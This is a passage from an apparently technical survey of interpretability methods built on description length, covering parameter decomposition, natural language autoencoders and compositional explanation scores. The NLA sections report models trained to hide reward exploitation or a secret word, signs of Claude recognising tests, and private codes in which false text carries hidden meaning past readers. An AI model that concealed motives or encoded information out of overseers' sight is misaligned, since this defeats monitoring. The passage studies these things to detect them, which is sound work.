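Suppose the piece with 1,024 uses combines two mechanisms with 512 uses each. If each token's explanation includes the pieces used on that token, the combined piece takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 bits for each of its numbers. As separate pieces, the two mechanisms require only 7.5 bits of precision, so the total falls to 2 × 512 × 7.5 = 7,680 bits. This is why the penalty for a piece used s times is roughly s log₂ s, which grows slightly faster than s.

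Splitting saves bits only because the sender transmits the pieces again for every token. If the sender transmitted them only once, the combined piece would take 8 bits per number and the two separate pieces 15, so splitting would lengthen the message. The penalty thus favours explanations that are individually short. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty's exact form largely by trial and error.

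### Grouping the pieces

A single mechanism may need several rank-one pieces, perhaps in different layers. To find such groups, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise a version of the mechanistic description length over a whole dataset. For k groups it is the sum of

sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of tokens that need at least one piece in group i, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in that group. The log₂ k bits are for a receiver who already has all the groups and only needs to know which ones a token uses. The other term is for a receiver who gets one token's explanation in isolation and so needs the pieces themselves.

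The procedure starts with every piece in its own group. It repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing among the few pairs that save the most bits, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped saving bits.

With about 1,024 groups and α = 8, two pieces that the network uses equally often should merge if they coincide on more than 62% of their uses. (The paper's formula for the effect of a merge counts the tokens that need both groups. It should count those that need at least one, since otherwise every merge would appear to save bits.)

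Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single pieces were usually interpretable already. The procedure also misses mechanisms whose pieces act at different positions in a text. A reply in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges the more basic limit that the method would have trouble separating mechanisms the network uses on every token.

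### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 matrices in a four-layer language model, which contain about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. Identifying those 205 takes at most about 2,700 bits, and they contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers in total. All 10,000 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. VPD therefore shortens the description of what happens on a single token, but it may not compress the network as a whole.

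The shorter descriptions lose some accuracy. In this table, the last column gives the share of its training after which the original network had reached the same loss:

| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

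With only the important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. When an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10%, but the two models are too different to tell from these figures which method is better.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. They replaced the model's four MLP layers (its blocks of non-linear neurons) with each method's reconstruction and measured how much the prediction loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, each to match one layer's activations. It lost this advantage when the transcoders were trained, like VPD, to match the model's final output. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

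However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. The best of those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 0.18 when given those activations. When each layer instead received the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that some transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of describing what each layer does. Measuring the average loss under only one set of conditions would not have revealed this.

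In a test of whether the pieces were interpretable, a language model saw several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. After importances below 0.1 were discarded, VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than features from transcoders trained to match the final output.

VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000 above). Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had more than one close match in the largest. For one type of transcoder, the figure was 57% after an eightfold increase in dictionary size.

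The number of pieces VPD finds is stable, but the pieces themselves differ between runs. When the team repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best matches between runs had an average similarity of 0.28. Identical pieces would score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01. The directions that pieces read or write matched better, at about 0.5, but ordinary transcoders reached 0.6 to 0.8 on their features' directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a short description can be accurate without being the only correct one.

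The researchers also tried editing the model through one piece that was important only for predicting emoticons. Changing the piece's output made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

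VPD did much worse in an independent test on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. On a similar odd-one-out test, VPD's pieces scored 0.20, no better than guessing, while pieces from their own method scored 0.62. VPD needs a good deal of tuning for each new model, so the gap may partly reflect how well they tuned it. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. It leaves out VPD's removal tests, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments, so little except the limited number of pieces prevents it from learning something like a lookup table.

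### How much robustness to demand

The tests above mostly used ordinary or random removals. To look for worse ones, Bushnaq and colleagues let the optimiser adjust how much of each unimportant piece to remove, and measured the effect on the model's predictions after different numbers of steps. Their measure was the KL divergence, the extra code length that results from encoding text with the altered predictions when the original ones are correct:

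| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would score at most about 11. After 160 steps the predictions were therefore further from the original than uniform guesses would be, although every removed piece was one that VPD had labelled unimportant. The labels hold under random removals and a short search, but not under a long one. (Even if a long search found nothing, that would not prove that no harmful combination exists.)

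Requiring complete robustness may be too strict. When a network has more mechanisms than neurons, the inactive mechanisms interfere slightly with the active ones. Their contributions mostly cancel, like the small errors in the compact proofs, but an optimiser can remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones. If 100 mechanisms each contribute +1 or −1 at random, removing the negative ones leaves a sum of about 50, which may change the output. Preventing this would require counting all 100 mechanisms as important, which would make the description much longer.

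To limit this problem when evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs and can't exploit the noise in a single one. The figures in the table already include this restriction, so noise in individual texts is probably not the main reason for the collapse. The researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

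They have no principled rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering removals someone would realistically make, such as deleting the pieces a model needs only for biology, and asking whether the model would still behave normally on other subjects. By that standard, rare failures under carefully chosen removals may not matter. But adversarial removal affects which explanation a researcher reaches. In the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team reports that adversarial removal seemed important for finding the pieces behind particular predictions, which casts some doubt on the parts of networks that other methods single out.

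### Parameters and computation

Even a fully robust list of pieces would not explain how the network turns an input into an output. The 205 pieces used for an average token form about 21,000 pairs, and the list doesn't show which of them interact or how the non-linear steps change their combined effect. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly some pieces influence others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without the model. Their early measurements suggest that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, though they don't consider this strong evidence.

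Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to minimise the length of a description of the whole computation, including these interactions, but they know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. The number of important pieces, their rank and how often the network uses them are easier to calculate, but two pieces that match on these measures could still differ in how complicated their effects are. They therefore regard the description length of the parameters as "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation.

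## Explanations in plain text, scored by reconstruction

The lists that SAEs and parameter decompositions produce mean little to a person until someone labels their entries. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) skips that step because its description is ordinary text. One language model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation vector into a few short passages of English, and a second, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and used it to examine Claude models before release. The score is the accuracy of the rebuilt vector, so nobody has to judge the text, but text that is mostly false can still score well.

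### How the two models learn

Both models start as copies of the network under study. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a simple linear step. If h is an activation scaled to length 1 and z is the text, training minimises

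L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over activations and over the texts that the verbalizer might write for each. The fraction of variance explained is then

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation.

Training can't start from plain copies of the network, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. It therefore begins with a *warm start*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

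In an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder's error can adjust the encoder directly. That doesn't work through a sequence of separately chosen words, so the main stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and the reward is minus the squared error.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the descriptions with higher rewards.
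4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step on the same descriptions.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, but a penalty for drifting from the style of the warm start helps keep it readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned to gibberish while FVE kept rising. The text also has a length limit, which is under 500 tokens for the Claude versions. The training passages are longer than that, so the verbalizer can't copy them out.

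### The text as a code

In description-length terms, the sender transmits the text and the receiver runs the reconstructor on it. Anthropic released an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so naming one token takes log₂ 152,000, or about 17.2, bits. Each explanation has at most 150 tokens and therefore takes at most about 2,580 bits. The activation it describes is a list of 3,584 numbers. The model card for the released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text used in training.

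| Code for one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 3,584 numbers at 16 bits each | 57,344 |
| All 3,584 numbers at 7 bits each | 25,088 |
| Best numerical code with an FVE of 0.752 | at most 3,600 |
| Text of 150 tokens | at most 2,580 |

The third row is a rate-distortion bound, calculated in the same way as the earlier one for GPT-2, at the FVE that the text achieves. The text is below this bound but, as with GPT-2, correlations between the numbers could make the true minimum lower.

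English is also predictable, so the ceiling overstates the length of the text. GPT-2's average loss of 3.3 on ordinary text is about 4.8 bits per token, and at that rate 150 tokens would take about 710 bits. But none of these figures includes the reconstructor, a language model with more than 5 billion parameters that supplies much of the information the text leaves out.

Training does not penalize length below the limit, so the text can contain padding. When a researcher subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward for a similar model, Qwen3-8B, the explanations became 28% shorter with no loss of FVE. A larger penalty made them about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by 0.015. Under the heaviest penalties, the explanations contained little except the last few words of the input. Those words are very useful for rebuilding the activation, but a researcher who has the input already knows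 them.

### Evidence that the text is informative

Reinforcement learning raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The explanations also became more useful to a grader recovering known facts from them, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, for example, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test by editing the explanations. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended roughly half the time. Replacing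 the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a different layer.

In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text had captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds to it much as it would to a new instruction. On this reading, the state influences the choice but need not be a belief.

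NLAs also helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

Anthropic also tested auditing agents on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it did so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. When the agents could search the pretraining data, which contained invented documents about the flaws, search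 alone did well and the NLA added nothing.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for this use in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

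### How much of the text is true

Many claims in the explanations are false. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. For the Opus 4.6 version, which had an FVE of 0.61, the input supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

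The released NLAs for open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of them and found that the input failed to support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. (An unsupported claim isn't always false of the activation, since it may concern what the model expects to come next.)

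It is unclear how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

All these figures concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's thinking matter more for safety and are much harder to check. Anthropic reports that, on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, explanations showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting tests to be more realistic tended to lower such rates. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state that only responded to artificial-looking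 prompts would behave the same way.

### Training from false descriptions

If reconstruction rewarded true descriptions, an NLA that started from false ones should either learn to produce true ones or score badly. An experiment from July 2026, which Lek and colleagues cite in support of their own findings, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's training code and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, they asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. Claude was less thorough in falsifying the end of each passage, and nearly always quoted the final words correctly.

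| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for claims that were nearly right. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap in FVE between the two NLAs to 0.02, but at the end one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the false-start version, 99.3% of the claims were still implausible after training. In the normal version, the claims became less plausible during training as the reconstructions improved.

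The experiment covers only one fairly small model, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents instead of the 100,000 that Anthropic used. Even their normal NLA was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, and the version they compared it with was worse still. The smaller training set probably isn't the main reason for the low figures, because Lek and colleagues found support for only about 7% of the claims from Anthropic's own released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, though they used a different judge and different criteria.

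Training did remove some kinds of false text. In another version, every description in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence never changed, it used up tokens under the length limit without carrying any information about the activation. Training may not remove false claims that vary with the input, since those can carry information.

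### How false text can carry true information

One hypothesis is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. The last paragraph of a typical explanation describes the final token of the input. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the others barely affects it. An NLA trained to write only this last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67 with less training.

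Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found something similar in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction became detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often fails to detect information that the activation is known to contain. Rewording the explanations did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the gist of the text.

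If this hypothesis is right, reconstruction hardly tests most of the sentences in an explanation. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. A false second claim would then lower the score only if it moved the rebuilt vector further from the original.

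Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the passage also hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic. The pattern was noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input rather than the model's reasoning.

The other hypothesis is that the false claims depend on the truth in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns the pattern. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "Peru" and "Portugal" whenever it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The text would be just as long and the FVE would be identical, but every claim about either country would be false. The two models would share a *private code*, in which words no longer have their ordinary meanings.

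The same trick works for any reversible swap of words of equal length, so no combination of length and reconstruction error can identify the truthful text. Only the warm start and the style penalty tie words to their usual meanings, but in the false-start experiment they tied words to the wrong meanings.

### Looking for private codes

If the verbalizer and reconstructor rely on a private code, rewording the text might break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an uninvolved language model rewrite explanations from a released NLA. This did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the explanation of a different activation.

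These are good tests for codes that depend on exact wording, but they could miss a code that depends on false content. If "Portugal" is code for Peru, a faithful French translation will still mention Portugal, and the reconstructor may still decode it as Peru.

Dingeto used a more direct test, which replaces the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen the verbalizer's output. Dingeto ran it on small artificial datasets made by filling gaps in a template, so the true content of every input was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Of the claims that carried them, between 53% and 89% affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with between 8% and 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse. This shows that ordinary training can produce private codes,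 but not how common they are in large NLAs. Repeating the swap on the false-start NLA would help decide between the two hypotheses.

Denamganaï also measured how well reconstruction distinguishes between competing explanations. An explanation won a comparison if the reconstructor turned it into a vector closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's own explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against versions of itself with one claim changed to something false, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points.

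The second result is not clear-cut because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own text was true, while Lek and colleagues found that most claims in the released NLAs were unsupported. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either.

### Other ways to score the text

Squared error also ignores some information that a bit count would include. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that narrows the direction down to "east or west" halves the possibilities, so it is worth one bit. But east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor has no best guess, and the expected squared error is 2 with or without the text.

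Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. The reward depends on how much the text helps remove the noise, summed over many noise levels. This approximates the log-probability of the activation given the text, which determines how many bits are still needed to describe the activation. In the example, the text "east or west" now gets a reward about one bit higher than an uninformative text.

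Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models. The last two columns give the share of claims that the input did not support or contradicted:

| Model | Squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions. Changing the score reduced the problem, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favours predicting the activation over describing the text accurately.

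*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the source text from the activation and uses a separate question-answering model, which doesn't change during training, to measure how much of the original information survives. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best competing method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. The separate model makes it harder for the method to rely on a private code, but the test concerns only what the input contained, so it can't confirm a claim about the reasoning of the model being explained.

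Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a simple linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of a new verbalizer's statements about which words the text contained were true after this training, up from 6%. An independent probe was more reliable than the verbalizer, ranking a true statement above a false one about 96% of the time. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't be applied to a finished model without further training.

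## Separating the length of a description from the difficulty of reading it

The text that a natural language autoencoder writes is easy to read, but much of it can be false. A description can also be short and accurate but too hard to follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that adds the length of a description to the difficulty of relating it to ideas a person already has. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, but its main ideas don't depend on it.

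### Parts, wiring and explanations

A *compositional model* separates a network's wiring, which is a diagram of connected boxes, from the functions that the boxes compute. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea and illustrates it with a model of how slippery the ground outside a house is. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler together determine how wet the ground is, which determines how slippery it is. Each step is a box containing a function, such as a list of the average rainfall in each season.

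A person can explain a box by its place in the diagram, for example by labelling it "average rainfall", or by working out what the function inside it does. The framework requires the two explanations to agree. If the box labelled "average rainfall" returned temperatures, the label would be wrong even if the model predicted slipperiness perfectly. This requirement excludes explanations that fit the behaviour of the whole model but misdescribe its parts. Tull and colleagues allow some boxes to have no label, as is normal in a neural network.

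Requiring exact agreement is too strict for a real network, so Gauderis and colleagues allow a tolerance. To test *compositional faithfulness*, they would rebuild a function from the explanation of each part and compare it with the function the part computes. *Behavioural faithfulness* is weaker, and requires only that the whole rewritten model gives nearly the same outputs as the original. Even with compositional faithfulness, small errors in many parts can add up, as they did in the compact proofs.

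They call such a rewriting a *refinement*, and many existing methods fit the definition. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match each layer's output, so it can't capture a mechanism spread over several layers. An attribution graph, which traces how features across the whole network influence each other, only has to match the final output. It can capture mechanisms that cross layers, but its parts don't have to correspond to anything in the original network.

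### Two kinds of complexity

Gauderis and colleagues define the *compositional description length* of a model and its explanation as

representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

*Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to send the wiring and then each part separately. Anyone who has the model and a coding scheme can calculate it. It covers how the parts connect, which the parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues leave out. *Interpretation complexity* is the number of bits needed to state how the parts relate to human concepts.

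Gauderis and colleagues call representation complexity objective and interpretation complexity subjective. Representation complexity still depends on the choice of code, but interpretation complexity also depends on the reader, so a network has no single interpretation complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation varies with the concepts a person already has and what they want to do. A doctor may need only a word to understand a part of the network that responds to a rare symptom, while a lawyer needs a paragraph. Someone who wants to guarantee a network's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour.

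Gauderis and colleagues calculate representation complexity for one small example, a linear classifier that takes 64 features and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They allow 16 bits for each box or connection and 8 bits for each weight:

| Version | Boxes and connections | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an earlier step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
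| Only the animal part uses the earlier step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version removes a connection and eight weights. It must give the same scores as the version before it, so those weights can't have had any effect. If they were zeros, a code with a short codeword for zero would have saved most of the same bits without any rewriting. The description could also be shorter than 1,744 bits. Every step is linear, so one could multiply out the two steps that lead to the animal scores. This would leave one table for animals and one for colours, with 128 weights and seven boxes and connections, and would take 1,136 bits. Gauderis and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and stress that their constants don't matter much, but it shows that a series of improvements can end with a description much longer than the shortest one.

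### The upper bound

Their main theorem states that the shortest possible description of an explanation is no longer than its compositional description length, apart from a small fixed overhead. The proof gives one way to send the explanation, in which the sender transmits the parts and the wiring, then the rule that relates the parts to human concepts, and the receiver applies the rule. The shortest description can't be longer than this message, whose length is the compositional description length plus the overhead for joining the pieces.

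The theorem is useful because no general procedure can find the shortest description, but a researcher could calculate this ceiling on its length if both kinds of complexity were measurable. However, a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. If two explanations had ceilings of 1,300 and 1,250 bits, and their shortest descriptions took 700 and 800 bits respectively, the explanation with the lower ceiling would be the longer one.

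### When the shorter network is the worse explanation

Suppose rewriting a network lowers its representation complexity. The *parsimony criterion* states that the total complexity, representation plus interpretation, stays the same or falls if and only if the rewrite saves at least as many bits on representation as it adds to interpretation. This follows directly from the definition, but it shows that a bit count for the network alone leaves out the bits added to interpretation.

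Take an invented network that predicts how slippery a path will be. One part measures rain and another measures frost. In a rewritten version, each part measures a mixture of the two, which lets later steps share some weights and connections:

| Bits for | Separate parts | Mixed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 200 | 180 |
| Functions of the parts | 800 | 720 |
| Representation complexity | 1,000 | 900 |
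| Interpretation complexity | 300 | 450 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,350 |

The rewriting saves 100 bits of representation, but an explanation of a mixture has to mention both rain and frost and give their proportions, which adds 150 bits of interpretation. The total rises by 50 bits, so the shorter network is the worse explanation. If the mixtures had added only 60 bits, the total would have fallen to 1,260 and the rewriting would have been worthwhile. For a real network, a researcher could fill in every row of this table except interpretation complexity and the total that depends on it.

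Splitting a network into ever smaller parts makes each part simpler but the diagram larger. Gauderis and colleagues expect the diagram to stay manageable, and cite a theorem about functions that break down into many small functions with only a few inputs each. These functions include everything a computer can calculate efficiently, and deep networks can approximate them efficiently. The diagram should therefore grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, but it could still be too large for a person to read. With 1,000 inputs, a diagram that grew with the cube of their number could have a billion boxes. The theorem also doesn't show that training organises a network in this way.

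### From compression to understanding

Since researchers can calculate only representation complexity, in practice they minimise that and hope that interpretation complexity doesn't rise. Gauderis and colleagues give an argument for expecting this to work, which has four premises:

1. A network that performs well has learned regularities in its task.
2. Regularities make a description compressible, so compression that keeps the important behaviour tends to isolate the mechanisms that use them.
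3. People can understand most of those mechanisms.
4. The code gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret.

The claim about regularities is fairly safe, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks also memorise answers and rely on collections of faulty shortcuts. It is less clear that compression isolates the right mechanisms. The blended features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model and the lookup table of Bushnaq and colleagues both scored well without capturing the true structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

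The fourth premise provides the formal guarantee. Gauderis and colleagues call a code *comonotonic* if, whenever it makes one network's description at least as short as another's, the reader finds that network at least as easy to interpret. With such a code, a rewriting that lowers representation complexity can't raise interpretation complexity, so the total must fall. The code in the invented example isn't comonotonic, because it uses fewer bits for the mixed parts even though they are harder to interpret.

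This condition alone is enough for the guarantee. The other three premises concern whether a shorter and more understandable version of the network exists.

Such a code is hard to build. Gauderis and colleagues suggest assigning higher probabilities, and so shorter descriptions, to networks that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical, which researchers generally expect to be easier to interpret. But checking that the code agrees with readers requires knowing how they rank networks, and counting bits was appealing largely because it avoided human judgement. Readers also differ, so a code that is comonotonic for one person may not be for another. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the classifier example doesn't meet the condition. They argue, plausibly, that separating the colour part from the animal part doesn't make the classifier harder to interpret, but they didn't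 measure this.

Anyone reluctant to assume that compressible networks are understandable can use a version of MDL that treats this as a hope instead of a belief. If the hope is mistaken, the code will be longer than necessary but will keep its worst-case guarantees. Those guarantees limit the number of wasted bits but don't ensure that anyone understands the result.

### Explanatory optimism

The premise that people can understand most of a network's important mechanisms is a version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *principle of explanatory optimism*. The principle applies to intelligences whose internal structure contains implicit explanations of what they do. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, provided that it falls within some limit on explanatory complexity. The weak form is the same claim limited to most of the important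 behaviour.

The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which affect a network's behaviour but which no person could ever grasp. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people might learn it with effort and a good explanation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, and proposes inventing words for the concepts that one side lacks. Learning a new word takes effort once, but the word might shorten many later explanations.

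Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that some minds may likewise be able to understand any mind in the same class. They don't define these classes, and they ask other researchers to formalise the principle and then prove or refute it.

Gauderis and colleagues correctly say that their formal results don't assume explanatory optimism. The upper bound and the parsimony criterion would hold even for a reader who found every part of a network nearly impossible to interpret, because interpretation complexity would then be enormous. The guarantee for comonotonic codes applies only if one has such a code. But their practical advice, to minimise representation complexity as a substitute for the total, does rely on optimism. They add that if a network has no simpler interpretation,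 one can tell this from a comonotonic code because every attempt to compress the network will fail. In practice, the attempts might also fail because the search wasn't good enough.

The strong version of the principle allows people ample time, memory aids and other tools, so it could be true even if interpretation takes too much time or effort to be practical. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which is well defined but more than any person can meaningfully process.

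Evidence could count for or against the weak principle once someone defines "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one possible measure, the share of variance explained. Another is how much of the network's performance remains when only the parts that people can explain are kept. The group-operation networks slightly support the principle, since Wu and colleagues found an explanation that fitted many of them well. Evidence against it is harder to obtain, because if people fail to explain a network after years of work, its concepts may be alien, or the researchers may have needed more time or better tools.

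### Measuring the difficulty of interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues calculated representation complexity only for the small classifier. They defined interpretation complexity but didn't calculate it for any network. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, how to measure the simplicity of an explanation is an open question. But researchers have measured two related quantities.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to get from a network's activations to human labels. They used ELMo, an early language model, and a *probe*, a small network trained to predict whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The sender and receiver both have the activations, and the sender transmits the labels with the probe's help. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe. For comparison, Voita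 and Titov repeated this with arbitrary labels, which gave each word a randomly chosen part of speech:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, arbitrary labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

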